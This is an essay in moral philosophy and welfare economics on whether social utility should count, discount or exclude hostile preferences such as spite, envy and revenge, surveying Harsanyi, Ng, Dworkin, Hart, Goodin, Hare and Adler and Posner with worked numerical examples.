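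Where removing hostile preferences conflicts with the Pareto principle, defenders of removal can reply that the principle should apply to people's own welfare. A procedure that adds up own welfare then satisfies it, because any change that improves everyone's own life raises the total. Kaplow and Shavell's proof remains valid, but it no longer applies to this procedure. The dispute is then about which version of the principle to support. The version based on preferences relies on the idea that nobody objects to a change, and the version based on own welfare relies on the idea that nobody's life goes worse. For most purposes these coincide, but when Anna and Bruno both have h = 1.2, neither objects to destroying the two units, even though both their lives go worse.

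The reply means overruling people who all want the same thing. If Anna and Bruno each receive a unit, neither will throw it away alone, because they would lose the unit and please only the other. But they would gladly sign a contract to destroy both units, and a court that followed the own-welfare version of the principle would have to refuse to enforce it.

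## Arguments for removing hostile preferences

A court would need a reason to refuse to enforce Anna and Bruno's contract to destroy two units, because it would be disregarding something they both want. The four best-known reasons differ in how many preferences they would exclude, and some apply to kindness as well as to spite.

### Goodwill towards Bruno and harm to Anna

Harsanyi's theorem works with all-in preferences, but Harsanyi did not think they should all count. Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, argued roughly as follows:

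1. Our moral commitments to other people rest on a general goodwill towards them.
2. However much goodwill we feel towards Bruno, it can't oblige us to help him hurt Anna out of ill will.
3. Social utility should include only those preferences that goodwill gives us some reason to satisfy.
4. So it should leave out preferences that come from ill will.

Harsanyi doesn't state the third step, but his conclusion depends on it. He would exclude sadism, envy, resentment and malice even if they were what he calls true preferences, meaning those a person would still have with all the facts, careful reasoning and a calm mind. Bruno remains a member of the moral community, though "not with his whole personality". He can still claim a share of the 100 units, but he can no longer claim that Anna should get less.

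The argument is weakest where it moves from the second step to the third. We often have some reason to do something without being obliged to do it. Perhaps goodwill towards Bruno gives us a weak reason to please him, and goodwill towards Anna gives us a stronger reason not to hurt her. His preference would then still have some weight, and we would have no obligation to help him only because her loss outweighs his satisfaction.

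A case in which the loss is the same size whoever bears it can test whether a hostile preference has no weight or is merely outweighed by the victim's loss. Suppose a council has to cut either Anna's grant or Carla's, and each grant is worth 10 units to the person who receives it. Bruno wants Anna to lose hers, and nobody has any feelings about Carla. If his preference has even a tiny weight, the council should cut Anna's grant. If it has none, the council should toss a coin. Most people would probably favour the coin, and "Bruno dislikes you" seems a poor answer to give Anna when she asks why she lost her grant. This supports Harsanyi's view that hostile preferences have no weight.

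The philosopher J. J. C. Smart's view gives a reason to doubt that reaction. According to *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang 2000), Smart held that no pleasure is bad in itself, not even a sadist's, and that sadists disgust us because in our world they always do harm. He could say that our preference for the coin is a good habit applied to an unusual case, where the harm is the same either way.

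Harsanyi's essay *Problems with act-utilitarianism and with malevolent preferences* (1988) gives a different reason for setting the weight to zero. Chang quotes its observation that if Nazis outnumbered Jews by a large enough ratio, the policy with the highest social utility would be to kill all the Jews. (R. M. Hare, a fellow utilitarian, thought such cases too fanciful to test a moral theory.) The same thing happened on a small scale in the town of 200, where 150 very mild dislikes were enough to make Anna's losses count as gains. If hostility is only outweighed rather than excluded, Anna's safety depends on how many people dislike her.

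That is a strong reason to give hostility no weight, but it rests on the consequences of counting hostility, not on the nature of goodwill. To get the result from goodwill alone, Harsanyi must also claim that goodwill towards people doesn't include wanting them to have whatever they want. This is plausible, since a friend can wish Bruno well without wanting his grudges satisfied.

But excluding malice fits awkwardly with what Harsanyi, in the same essay, calls preference autonomy, the principle that only a person's own wants can ultimately settle what is good for that person. Harsanyi could answer that preference autonomy concerns what is good for Bruno, while the exclusion of malice concerns what the rest of us owe him. Social utility would then no longer measure how well everyone is doing, judged by their own preferences.

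The legal scholar Donald Regan raised a related problem about true preferences in *On Preferences and Promises* (1985). If satisfying preferences is what matters, he asked, what good does it do a woman to satisfy a preference she would have under ideal conditions while disappointing the one she actually has? Removing malice avoids the hardest form of this question, because nobody claims that the removal benefits Bruno. But in both cases Harsanyi needs something other than preference satisfaction to decide which preferences count.

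Harsanyi also had no general test for which preferences to exclude. He mentions the German philosopher Leonard Nelson, who held that we need respect only people's legitimate interests, and regrets that Nelson gave no clear criterion for legitimacy. Resentment is the hardest item on Harsanyi's list to justify excluding. If Anna has cheated Bruno, goodwill towards him might well include some sympathy with his wish to see her punished.

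### Counting the same welfare more than once

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argues in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* (1999) that a sum of everyone's welfare already includes Anna's at full weight. Adding other people's concern for her would count her welfare a second time, so we should add up each person's own welfare and leave out their concern for others. This argument doesn't require any judgement about motives.

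In Ng's example, one person cares only about his own welfare. A second person cares about her own welfare plus half of his.

| Outcome | His welfare | Her welfare | His utility | Her utility | Total welfare | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 7 | 2 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| y | 6 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 11 |

Total welfare is higher in x, but total utility is higher in y. Ng thinks x is clearly better. If we ignore who gets what, one person has a welfare of 2 in either case, and the other has 7 in x but only 6 in y. Total utility is higher in y only because she cares about him, so his welfare counts once in his own utility and again, at half weight, in hers. Yet she prefers x herself, since her utility is 8 in x and 5 in y.

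If Bruno is hostile, the extra count is negative, and Anna's welfare gets less weight than his. Ng's argument therefore supports setting λ to zero.

However, this argument assumes that we should add up welfare. Someone who wants to add up preferences can reply that Anna's and Bruno's are separate preferences about the same thing. If two neighbours want the council to save the same tree, counting both wishes doesn't count the tree twice.

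Ng argues that happiness is what ultimately matters, and that Harsanyi's own reasoning leads to this conclusion. Harsanyi refuses to count spurious preferences, such as a neurotic's compulsion to wash his hands many times a day. But Ng points out that it would be good to cure the man and bad to just deny him water. Ng thinks the best explanation is that the cure makes him happier and the lack of water makes him miserable.

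Harsanyi (1992), in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, had already rejected happiness as the standard. People want real achievements and real friends, not just the illusion of having them. Parents who make sacrifices for their children mainly want the children to be happy, not themselves. So Ng's argument succeeds if we accept that welfare is what counts, but it gives someone who starts from preferences little reason to accept this.

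Ng agrees that people care about others for more than the pleasure it brings them. He imagines a Devil who gives you two seconds to press one of two buttons. The first gives you 1,000 trillion units of happiness and sends everyone else to hell. The second gives you 999 trillion and everyone else 100 trillion each. You will forget the choice at once, so you can't feel guilty or proud of it. Ng expects most people to press the second button, even though it would leave them slightly less happy. Someone with the reverse preference, a purely hostile one, would give up a trillion units to send everyone else to hell, knowing that they would never enjoy the thought of it.

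Ng would ignore only pure concern of this kind, which he calls the "concerning" effect. He would still count the "minding" effect, where other people's fortunes change how happy someone is. In his example, one of two women has to die, and they draw lots. One is single and has no close friends, and the other has many relatives who would grieve for her. Most people would hope that the woman with relatives survives, because her death would cause more suffering. Ng thinks that this suffering should count, and that including it is not double counting.

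The same rule counts the pleasure people take in someone's loss. Suppose each of the 150 people in the town becomes 0.01 units happier for every unit Anna loses, rather than only wanting her to be worse off. If the town takes 100 units from her and the others lose 40 as a result, their pleasure amounts to 150 units. Total welfare rises by 10, as it did when the town counted all-in preferences. Setting λ to zero doesn't help Anna, because the others' pleasure in her loss is now part of their own welfare.

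Cases like this may be common. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams that Chang discusses, a prejudiced majority finds it very disagreeable just to know that a minority is present. Ng accepts that we may have to disregard many such feelings in practice, because of the difficulties and side effects of counting them, but his argument gives no reason to disregard them in principle. Harsanyi's argument gives such a reason because it excludes the hostile feelings themselves.

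### Equal treatment

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin reached a similar conclusion from the idea of equality. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) he distinguished personal preferences, about what one gets oneself, from external preferences, about what other people get. His argument runs:

1. Utilitarianism appeals to us because it gives everyone's wishes the same weight.
2. If external preferences count, Anna's chance of getting what she wants depends partly on how much other people respect or like her.
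3. A procedure that makes her chances depend on this does not treat her as an equal.
4. So utilitarians should count only personal preferences.

Dworkin's example is a law school that excludes black applicants. A white applicant may support the policy because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. Dworkin would count only the personal preference. A white man's preference for having only white classmates is harder to classify, because it is about his own life but he may have it only because of his prejudice. H. L. A. Hart explains that Dworkin would treat this "parasitic" preference as external. Dworkin's rule would therefore exclude much of the discomfort that Ng's would count.

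Dworkin also called counting external preferences a form of double counting. Hart (1979) denied this in *Between Utility and Rights*. Suppose some people want a swimming pool, and neighbours who never swim support them. Each person's preference is still counted once. Real double counting would mean giving a Brahmin two votes and an Untouchable one. Ignoring the neighbours because they had nothing to gain would be "undercounting", and would fail to treat them as equals.

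The same reasoning applies if a neighbour opposes the pool out of spite. His preference and the swimmer's each count once. The result may still be terrible, for instance if a majority votes to stop a minority from worshipping. But Hart insisted on separating objections to a decision from objections to how people reached it. If nobody should ever lose the freedom to worship, taking it away is wrong even after a fair count.

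Chang describes two replies that Dworkin later gave. First, Dworkin said that the phrase "double counting" was only "meant to summarize the argument, not to make it". Second, he considered a Nazi who wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied because of who they are. This preference amounts to a theory of whose preferences should count, and it contradicts the utilitarian theory that everyone's should count equally. Dworkin argued that utilitarians can't claim their own theory is true and also be neutral about a preference that presupposes it is false.

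Chang doubts there is a contradiction here. A utilitarian can think a theory is false, argue against it, and still count the satisfaction its believers would get from seeing it put into practice. Kaplow and Shavell do this with people's "tastes for fairness". The position is consistent, though awkward, since policy then depends on the popularity of views the utilitarian thinks are wrong. Dworkin's reply would also remove too much, because it applies to any preference based on a rival moral theory, including John Rawls's egalitarian theory of justice.

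The reply also removes too little, because many hostile preferences involve no theory. Bruno can believe that Anna's wishes matter as much as anyone's and still want her to be poorer. The reply works better against retributive preferences, which usually come with a view about what a wrongdoer deserves, but most people would want to remove spite like Bruno's first.

Dworkin's second step is well supported, since Anna's weight in the town's total did depend on how many people disliked her. Whether this is unequal treatment depends on what has to be equal. For Hart it is the weight of each person's preferences, and for Dworkin it is closer to the weight of each person's own life. Neither standard follows from the idea of equality alone. But Hart's view implies that the town treats Anna as an equal even when it would make everyone slightly poorer in order to make her much poorer, which is difficult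 to believe. Hart could reply that Anna needs a right that nobody can outvote, rather than a different way of counting preferences.

### Preferences about preferences

In *Laundering preferences* (1986), the political theorist Robert Goodin tries to remove hostile preferences in a way that even a defender of counting every preference could accept. The paper begins with a hungry man who is also a sadist. If we measure only his satisfaction, we can't distinguish feeding him from indulging his sadism. Goodin proposes to "launder" preferences by filtering some out before adding up the rest.

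He defends this partly by pointing out that people have preferences about their own preferences. Bruno may be ashamed of envying Anna, wish he didn't, and hope an arbitrator will ignore his envy. Anyone who claims to respect everything Bruno wants must respect this wish too. If it is stronger than his envy, the arbitrator follows Bruno's wishes by leaving the envy out. The "decent envier", who wants a rival to lose but would never press the secret button, seems to be such a person.

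But Bruno may not be ashamed of his hatred. Anna most needs protection from a committed hater, but such a person wants his hatred to count, so his preferences about his own preferences give no reason to remove it.

One could reply that few people would defend their spite in public. Abbink and Sadrieh's experiment gives this some support, since students did damage far more often when it was hidden. But people may hide what they do only because they fear revenge, and racists have often defended their preferences openly.

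A bolder reply is that we respect preferences only because we respect the people who have them, so we have no reason to count a preference for degrading somebody. This would justify excluding even the committed hater's hostile preferences, but the justification no longer rests on anything he wants. It is close to what Harsanyi and Dworkin had already argued, and the same objections apply. Goodin's argument is therefore most useful where people regret their hostility, because removing it then overrides nobody.

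Filtering out hostile preferences before adding up the rest removes their influence, while adding up all preferences and then using rights to rule out certain results only limits it. Suppose the town counts hostility in full but gives Anna a right not to lose more than 20 units. The weight on her welfare is still −0.5, so taking 20 units from her raises the total by 10, and the town will do it if the others lose less than 10 between them.

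If the town removes hostile preferences instead, it will take 20 units from Anna only when other people gain more than 20. But it will also take 100 units from her if the others gain 101. A right would prevent that, so Anna has reason to want one as well as the removal of hostile preferences.

To filter preferences, officials have to know why people want what they want, but a court can enforce a right without knowing anyone's motives. Dworkin's theory of rights relies on this difference. He thought it practically impossible to separate personal from external preferences in an ordinary vote, so he proposed limiting the results of votes through rights to those liberties that external preferences were likely to defeat.

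Hart found two odd consequences of this argument. As a society became more tolerant, its members would have fewer rights, because there would be less prejudice to guard against. And the argument would give no rights to people living under a tyrant who didn't claim to serve the general welfare. A filter on hostile preferences doesn't have the first problem, because in a tolerant society it would have nothing to remove.

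### What happens to a parent's love

Ng's and Dworkin's arguments apply to any concern for other people, so they exclude loving preferences along with hostile ones. Suppose a council can fund a course for a child, Lea, who would gain 10 units of welfare from it, or for an adult, David, who would gain 14. Nobody else has any feelings about David. Lea has two loving parents, and Bruno dislikes her.

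For each unit that Lea gains, the contributions to the total are:

| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Lea's own welfare | 1 |
| Her parents' concern for her, apart from their own happiness | 0.8 |
| Her parents' happiness at seeing her do well | 0.2 |
| Bruno's hostility, apart from his own happiness | −0.3 |
| Bruno's unhappiness at seeing her do well | −0.1 |

The choice between Lea and David then depends on which of these the council counts.

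| What the council counts | Value of Lea's 10 units | Who gets the course |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 16 | Lea |
| Everything but hostility (Harsanyi, 1977) | 20 | Lea |
| Welfare, including feelings about others (Ng) | 11 | David |
| Personal preferences only (Dworkin) | 10 | David |

The last figure assumes that Dworkin would treat the parents' happiness as external. Ng objects that a mother may suffer more from her child's death than from starvation. He suggests Dworkin might answer that the death also affects the mother's own opportunities. If the parents' happiness counts as personal, Lea's 10 units are worth 12, and David still gets the course. Goodin's argument favours Lea. Her parents presumably want their love to count, so her gain is worth 20 if Bruno wants his hostility left out and 16 if he doesn't.

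Ng accepts that the parents' pure concern should not count. He compares this to the law on neglect, which should ensure that children's welfare counts as much as their parents' but not more. Dworkin also accepts the conclusion, and explicitly includes altruistic preferences among the external ones. Hart rejects it because the parents are in the same position as the neighbours who supported the pool.

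Harsanyi seems to have changed his mind about whether altruistic preferences should count. Chang explains that in Harsanyi's early work, social utility includes people's special concern for their family and friends. This fits the argument from goodwill, because helping parents to help their child involves no ill will towards anyone. But Ng reports that by 1995 Harsanyi wanted to exclude all external preferences, including altruistic ones.

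A procedure that excludes love can reject a change that everyone involved prefers. Suppose a mother gives her son's welfare a weight of 1.5 in her utility, and she can give up 12 units of her own welfare to bring him 10. She would gladly do it, because his gain is worth 15 to her, and he wants it too. But their total welfare falls by 2, so a procedure that adds up only each person's own welfare has to count her sacrifice as a change for the worse. This is the Pareto objection again, and it is harder to dismiss here than when Anna and Bruno wanted to destroy two units. Ng would normally let parents decide for the family, but mainly because their concern is usually sufficient and interference would be difficult and have side effects.

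Keeping love while excluding hatred also has a drawback. An orphan who gained 10 units from the course would add only 10 to the total, half as much as Lea, because nobody else cares about him. Favouritism can also have some of the same effects as hostility. Chang describes a white man who wishes black people no harm, and is even pleased when they do well, but is more pleased when white people do. Suppose the town's groups of 150 and 50 feel no hostility, but everyone puts a weight of 0.01 on the welfare of each other member of their own group. A unit of welfare then adds 2.49 to the total if it goes to someone in the larger group and 1.49 if it goes to someone in the smaller one. Maximising the total would mean taking a whole unit from a minority member to give 0.6 of a unit to a majority member.

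Still, favouritism can't reduce the weight on anyone's welfare below 1. The minority loses only when somebody in the majority gains, and goodwill alone never gives the town a reason to destroy what the minority has. Hostility gave it that reason at the same weight of 0.01. So there is a case for excluding hatred but keeping love, regardless of which motive is more admirable.

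## Arguments for counting them, and the cases of revenge and envy

Anyone who gives Bruno's hostile preference no weight has to explain why pleasing him is worth nothing. The classical utilitarians thought it was worth something. In *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham describes a man who acts from malice, envy or cruelty and enjoys the thought of his adversary's pain. Bentham expects this "wretched pleasure" to be impure, and perhaps faint and short, but he thinks that taken by itself, "before any bad consequences arrive", it is as good as any other pleasure of the same strength. On this view, malice is bad only because of its consequences, such as Anna's pain.

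### A sadist with nobody to hurt

In his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, J. J. C. Smart tests this claim by imagining a universe whose only conscious being is a sadist, who delights in his false belief that others exist and are in torment. Smart prefers this universe to an empty one, and to one whose only inhabitant has the same false belief but grieves over it, because the sadist is happy and has nobody to harm.

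Smart admits that it is hard not to feel disgust at the sadist, but he attributes this to the harm that sadists do in our world. He compares it to the disgust we would feel for cheese if we had received an electric shock every time we tasted it as children. This is plausible, but a similar explanation would fit our admiration for kindness, since kind people usually do good. So our disgust might mislead us about the lone sadist, but Smart hasn't shown that it does.

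Even if Smart is right, his example supports counting only the sadist's pleasure. The sadist wants other beings to suffer and none do, so his preference goes unsatisfied. Conversely, if Anna suffers and Bruno never hears about it, his preference that she suffer is satisfied but he gets no pleasure from it.

| Case | Does Bruno get pleasure? | Does Bruno get what he wants? |
|---|---|---|
| Anna is fine, but he believes she is suffering | Yes | No |
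| Anna suffers, but he never finds out | No | Yes |
| Anna suffers, and he knows it | Yes | Yes |

Bentham's and Smart's arguments therefore support counting only the pleasure that a hostile preference brings. That pleasure is part of Bruno's own welfare, as Ng also held, so it counts even when λ is zero.

Counting only the pleasure can, oddly, favor lying. Suppose Bruno would get 5 units of pleasure from learning that Anna had lost 20. Taking the 20 units from her would lower total happiness by 15, but falsely telling him that she had lost them would raise it by 5. Someone who counts only pleasure should therefore tell the lie, if nobody will find out. Counting preferences gives no such reason to lie, because Bruno wants Anna to actually be poorer, and the lie doesn't make her poorer.

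The philosopher Geoffrey Scarre argued that utilitarians needn't treat sadistic pleasure as a gain, because sadists undermine their own self-respect, which happiness requires. Hugh Upton replies in *Scarre on Evil Pleasures* that such pleasures may plausibly undermine self-respect in part, but that this isn't enough to solve the problem. A man who is proud of his hatred may not lose any self-respect.

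### Hare's equal count and the size of the crowd

R. M. Hare defended counting the preferences themselves. As Coetzee (1992) explains in a thesis on his work, Hare started from two formal features of moral language. A moral judgement applies to every similar case, and it commits the speaker to acting on it. Hare's argument in *Moral Thinking* (1981) runs roughly as follows:

1. If I say that I ought to harm Anna, I must accept that someone should do the same to me if I were in her position, with her preferences.
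2. If I fully imagine being in her position, I acquire a preference about what should happen to me there, and it is as strong as hers.
3. The same goes for everyone else my action affects, including Bruno.
4. So I should do whatever best satisfies all these preferences together, as if they were all mine.

These steps don't depend on why people want what they want. In his reply to Harsanyi, Hare held that malevolent preferences count as much as any others, and he expected the victims' preferences to outweigh them.

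The second step is doubtful. I may hope that nobody would indulge me if I became a sadist, and vividly imagining the sadism need not change my mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, posterity is "unlikely to ratify the logical validity of his theory". But people could accept counting preferences equally for other reasons, so Hare's prediction about victims still matters.

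The prediction can fail when the crowd is large. Justice with Michael Sandel's *Thrown To The Lions* (2011), a discussion page for a Harvard course, asks whether a utilitarian could condemn the Romans for throwing Christians to lions if enough spectators enjoyed it. If the victim loses 10,000 units and each spectator's preference for watching him die is worth 0.2, his loss is five times the combined gain of 10,000 spectators. With 50,000 spectators the gain equals the loss, and with more it exceeds the loss. Discounting the spectators' preferences by half only raises the break-even point to 100,000 spectators.

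A defender of equal counting can point out that the Romans had other entertainment. If a chariot race would please each spectator 95 per cent as much, the killing adds only 0.01 units per person, and it would take a million spectators to outweigh the victim's loss. A staged death might please them just as much as a real one, as long as they believed it. These replies work only if the crowd wants excitement. If it hates Christians and wants this one dead, no substitute will do. So Hare's expectation is reasonable for two people or a small group, but not for a crowd of unlimited size.

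Hare also replied by distinguishing critical thinking, in which we weigh everyone's preferences, from everyday intuitive thinking, in which we follow simple moral rules. People are bad at estimating how much others will suffer, especially others they dislike, and cruel tastes may grow stronger when indulged. A rule of ignoring cruel wishes could therefore satisfy more preferences in the long run than weighing them case by case. Someone who believes in principle that λ should be 1 might still tell every court and ministry to set it to zero. This gives Anna most of the protection that Harsanyi wanted for her, but only as long as the rule does satisfy more preferences, whereas Harsanyi's exclusion protects her regardless of the size of the crowd.

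### Who decides which preferences are bad?

Anyone who removes hostile preferences must first identify them, and an official with that power could misuse it. A government might class a strike as envy of the owners, or a protest as hatred of the police, and then leave the strikers' or protesters' wishes out of its calculations. Counting every preference according to its strength gives no one this power.

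Critics of regulation make a similar argument about irrational preferences. Law & Liberty's *Can Behavioral Economics Justify the Unbound Regulator?* compares officials who correct consumers' preferences with a government that changes election results because it thinks the voters are biased. The comparison also fits hostile preferences fairly well, because we don't ask voters for their motives even when we suspect that some of them vote out of spite.

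Honest officials would also make mistakes, and these matter more if hostility is rare. Suppose 1,000 tenants ask a city to fine a landlord, and 100 of them only want to hurt him. Officials recognise 90 per cent of these, but also misjudge 20 per cent of the other 900. They throw out 90 hostile requests and 180 legitimate ones, so two thirds of the people they ignore had a real complaint.

The usual reply is that counting everything is a moral choice too, and that being neutral between preferences isn't the same as being neutral between people. An official who counts all 150 dislikes in the town of 200 makes Anna 100 units poorer, and can't defend this by saying that they only did the arithmetic. The official chose to treat preferences about Anna's life as claims on it, and also chose whose preferences to count, what scale to put them on, and whether strength matters.

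Full counting is open to misuse as well. A politician who persuades people to hate a minority increases the weight counted against it, so full counting gives power to people who are good at stirring up hostility. Removal instead gives power to the officials who classify preferences. Which is more dangerous depends on whether a society has more reason to fear abuse by officials or by demagogues.

The neutrality argument is strongest against letting officials judge each person's motives. It is weaker against a fixed public rule, such as Dworkin's rule of leaving out every external preference, because officials needn't decide which preferences are wicked. They would still have to separate external preferences from personal ones, and would have to leave out external preferences that come from love as well as those that come from hatred.

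Wrongly excluding a preference also does less harm than it may appear to. If the city wrongly decides that a tenant is spiteful, it ignores his wish that the landlord lose money but must still count his own interest in a lower rent. A mistake would do the most harm to people whose whole complaint is about somebody else's conduct, such as a victim who wants her attacker punished.

### What could justify a particular discount?

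Anyone who discounts hostile preferences must still justify choosing one λ over another, even if discounting can look like a fair compromise between counting them fully and removing them.

One reason to discount a preference could be doubt about its motive. Suppose Bruno objects to Anna's plan to extend her house. A planning officer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that he is worried about losing light and a 70 per cent chance that he just wants to thwart Anna, so she gives his objection 30 per cent of its full weight. If she learned his motive, she would count the objection fully or not at all. She therefore favours removing objections meant only to thwart someone, and discounts Bruno's only because she can't tell whether it is one of them.

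Moral doubt can justify a value of λ that remains even when the officer learns more about Bruno. If she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Hare is right and an 80 per cent chance that Harsanyi is, she could set λ to 0.2, provided that both theories' verdicts fit on one scale. But at λ = 0.2, 500 people with a hostility weight of 0.01 towards Anna are enough to cancel the weight on her welfare completely. With more than 500, the officer would treat Anna's losses as gains because of a theory that she thinks is probably false.

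Discounting may also be needed to reach an agreement, as when an arbitrator counts just enough of Bruno's hostility to stop him walking out. The λ chosen this way reflects Bruno's power to refuse, so it gives no reason to count his hostility in a vote or a sum, where he has no such power.

Research on cost-benefit analysis, in which governments add up what a project is worth to people and subtract what it costs them, suggests a better basis. In *Rethinking Cost-Benefit Analysis*, the legal scholars Adler and Posner (1999) defend the method as a reasonable way to maximise overall welfare when people's preferences are undistorted or analysts can reconstruct undistorted ones. Their *Implementing Cost-Benefit Analysis When Preferences Are Distorted* (2000) calls a preference distorted if satisfying it doesn't make the person better off. Adler and Posner's list includes uninformed preferences,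 preferences adapted to poor circumstances, disinterested preferences, and "objectively bad" ones, which they suggest agencies should sometimes discount.

This definition suggests a way to set λ. Suppose Bruno would give up to 10 units to have Anna lose her garden, but her loss would make his life only 2 units better. If we count preferences because satisfying them improves people's lives, his wish should count for 2, so λ is 0.2. If he would never hear about her loss, λ is zero. Unlike the other numbers, this one follows from a principle. But the 2 units are his pleasure at her loss, so the principle has the same weakness as Ng's. If enough people enjoyed Anna's loss, their pleasure could still outweigh it.

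Adler and Posner developed the approach in a 2006 book. According to *Regulatory tool*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, they would "launder" poorly informed preferences and ignore disinterested ones, which come from people's moral views rather than their own interests. This leaves only preferences that would survive ideal reflection and that bear on the person's own welfare.

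The first filter removes hostility that rests on a mistake. If Bruno hates Anna because he wrongly thinks she cheated him, he would have no grudge to count once he knew the facts. This filter doesn't remove the spite of someone who already knows all the facts. The second filter removes that spite, except for the pleasure the spiteful person takes in the other person's losses. For pure hostile preferences, using both filters works better than any fixed discount above zero, because the result doesn't depend on how many people share the preference.

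But the second filter also removes moral concern. In the review's example, a resident of Alaska wants a job in the oil industry, and someone who will probably never visit wants the coastline kept pristine. Adler and Posner would probably give more weight to the resident's job, though the review notes that an environmentalist might do the opposite. Posner later took a different view in *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Posner and Sunstein, 2017), which calls it a mistake for agencies to ignore moral values, partly because people care deeply about those values and lose welfare when they are violated.

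Posner and Sunstein's argument makes it harder to exclude hostile preferences. A man who thinks a minority's religion insults God may feel real distress when he sees its members worship. An agency that counts the environmentalist's distress because it is real needs a separate reason to ignore his. It could call his preference objectively bad, but under the neutrality argument, agencies should avoid that kind of judgement.

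### Revenge, resentment, relative pay and sport

Many real wishes for another person's loss also include a reasonable demand, and each treatment has to separate that demand from the wish for the loss. In the table, "counts when λ = 0" means that the wish concerns the wisher's own welfare, so it still counts after hostile preferences are removed.

| Wish | Hostile? | Claim of justice? | Counts when λ = 0? |
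|---|---|---|---|
| A victim wants to be safe from her attacker | No | Yes | Yes |
| She wants him to suffer for what he did | Yes | Yes, up to what he deserves | No |
| A tenant wants an unlawful overcharge back | No | Yes | Yes |
| He wants the landlord to lose the money, whoever gets it | Yes | Yes, if the landlord did wrong | No |
| A worker wants a better-paid colleague's pay cut | Yes | Only if the difference is unfair | No |
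| He doesn't want her to outbid him for a flat | No | Usually not | Yes |
| A runner wants to beat her rival | No | No | Yes |

Suppose a man attacks Elena in the street. She may want him in prison because she is afraid of him, or because prison would deter other attackers. But if she would still want him to suffer when he could no longer hurt anyone and nobody else would ever know, she has a retributive preference. That preference is hostile in the sense used here, but it may still be a claim of justice. It is more likely to be one if she would drop it on learning that he was innocent, would want the same punishment if he had attacked a stranger, and would accept a limit on the sentence, since wanting him to suffer without limit goes beyond justice.

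Counting Elena's preference in full makes her attacker's sentence depend on how vengeful she is. Suppose two men commit the same crime, and each would lose 100 units from a year in prison. Elena has a hostility weight of 1.2 towards her attacker, while the other victim has forgiven hers. If nobody else is affected, Hare's method favours prison for the first man but not the second, because Elena's 120 units of satisfaction exceed her attacker's loss. Removing her preference is better because it treats the two men alike. But it allows punishment only for the sake of people's welfare, so if prison protected nobody, both men would go free.

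People who think that wrongdoers deserve punishment will find neither result acceptable. They can get a better one by deciding separately what the attacker deserves, rather than counting Elena's wish in a sum. Adler and Posner allow this, because their "weak welfarism" treats overall welfare as one moral consideration among others. Elena could then report the crime, give evidence and demand a proper sentence, and the court could hear her demand fully without basing the sentence's length on how much she hates the man. Her fear would still count as part of her own welfare under every theory.

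Tomas is a poor tenant whose landlord has unlawfully overcharged him by 200 units. A court could order the landlord to repay Tomas, to pay the 200 to the city, or to destroy it. If Tomas supports only repayment, he wants his own money back and has no hostile preference. If he also supports paying the city, he may think that nobody should profit from breaking the law. If he supports destroying the money, he wants the landlord to be poorer even when nobody gains. He might still want this because he thinks nobody should profit from breaking the law, so it also helps to ask whether he would resent the landlord's wealth if it were honestly earned. If so, he is probably envious as well.

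How people act when they have the power themselves is also evidence. *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game* (Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues, 2014) compared how people answered unfair offers with how they behaved in a dictator game, where one player divides the money and the other can't refuse. In two large experiments, the people who refused unfair offers included one group who shared fairly as dictators and another who were spiteful. If Tomas would overcharge tenants of his own, we have less reason to believe that he objects to the landlord's conduct on principle.

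Setting λ to zero works fairly well for Tomas, because he keeps his whole claim to the 200 units. Only his wish that the landlord shouldn't profit goes uncounted, and a law against keeping unlawful gains can protect that without measuring anyone's resentment. Harsanyi's list of motives to exclude is more dangerous for him, because it includes resentment. A careless official could dismiss the whole complaint because Tomas is obviously angry. Landlords also have an interest in describing their tenants' complaints as envy, so the neutrality argument is especially relevant here.

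The worker cares only about how his pay compares with a colleague's. His wish for her to earn less is hostile unless he is competing with her for something that goes to the better-paid person. It is a claim of justice only if the difference is unfair, for instance if she earns more for the same work.

Suppose his colleague feels the same way, and each cares only about the difference between their pay. If we count these preferences in full, a raise of 10 units for both is worth nothing, because neither gets ahead, and taking 10 units from both does no harm. That is hard to accept, since pay buys food and housing. Adler and Posner's first filter might help, because a worker who thought about what his pay buys would probably not care only about the difference.

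But relative pay can affect a person's own welfare. Some goods are positional, meaning that how much one person benefits from them depends on what others have. If there is only one flat near a good school, a raise for the colleague may let her outbid him. He then loses the flat whether or not he envies her, and the loss counts even when λ is zero. So a government that removes envy from its calculations should still check whether one person's raise reduces what another person's money can buy.

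Rules can also protect people from competing for rank even if the rules give no weight to envy. Suppose two workers value their pay for what it buys, but each also gains half a unit for every unit by which their pay exceeds the other's, and loses half a unit for every unit by which it falls short. Overtime earns 5 units and takes 6 units of effort. A worker who does it alone gets 5 − 6 + 2.5 = 1.5, and the other gets −2.5. If both do it, neither has a lead and each gets −1. Each is better off doing overtime whatever the other does, so both do it and end up worse off than if neither had. A limit on hours would help both. Someone who ignored the lead would also favour the limit, because each worker puts in 6 units of effort to earn 5.

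Sport is the easiest case. A runner who wants to beat her rival wants the medal, and would be happy for the rival to do well in races she isn't running in herself. If she still hopes after retiring that the rival breaks a leg and never runs again, she is spiteful. Every theory counts a runner's wish to win, and her rival's equal wish balances it.

A football fan who enjoys seeing another club lose, even when the result doesn't affect his own, has a hostile preference. He is close to Smart's harmless sadist, since the players agreed to risk losing and his pleasure doesn't change the score. Bentham seems right that such a pleasure is not wrong in itself. But if a league decided matches by adding up the fans' preferences, the less popular club would always lose. We can let people enjoy a rival's defeat without letting their hostility decide the result.

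### Does fairness depend on spite?

Another argument for tolerating hostility is that it may deter unfair treatment. A landlord who expects tenants to get angry may decide not to overcharge them. *The evolution of fairness through spite* (Forber and Smead, 2014) argues that even spite that has nothing to do with wrongdoing can help fair behaviour to evolve.

The model uses an ultimatum game in which the proposer can offer only an even split or 10 per cent. Some players make unfair offers and accept anything, and some make fair offers and accept anything. Others make fair offers but refuse unfair ones. The spiteful type makes unfair offers and also refuses them. Types that earn more become more common over time. When players meet at random, the spiteful type dies out, and about 71 per cent of simulated populations end up with only players who make unfair offers and accept anything.

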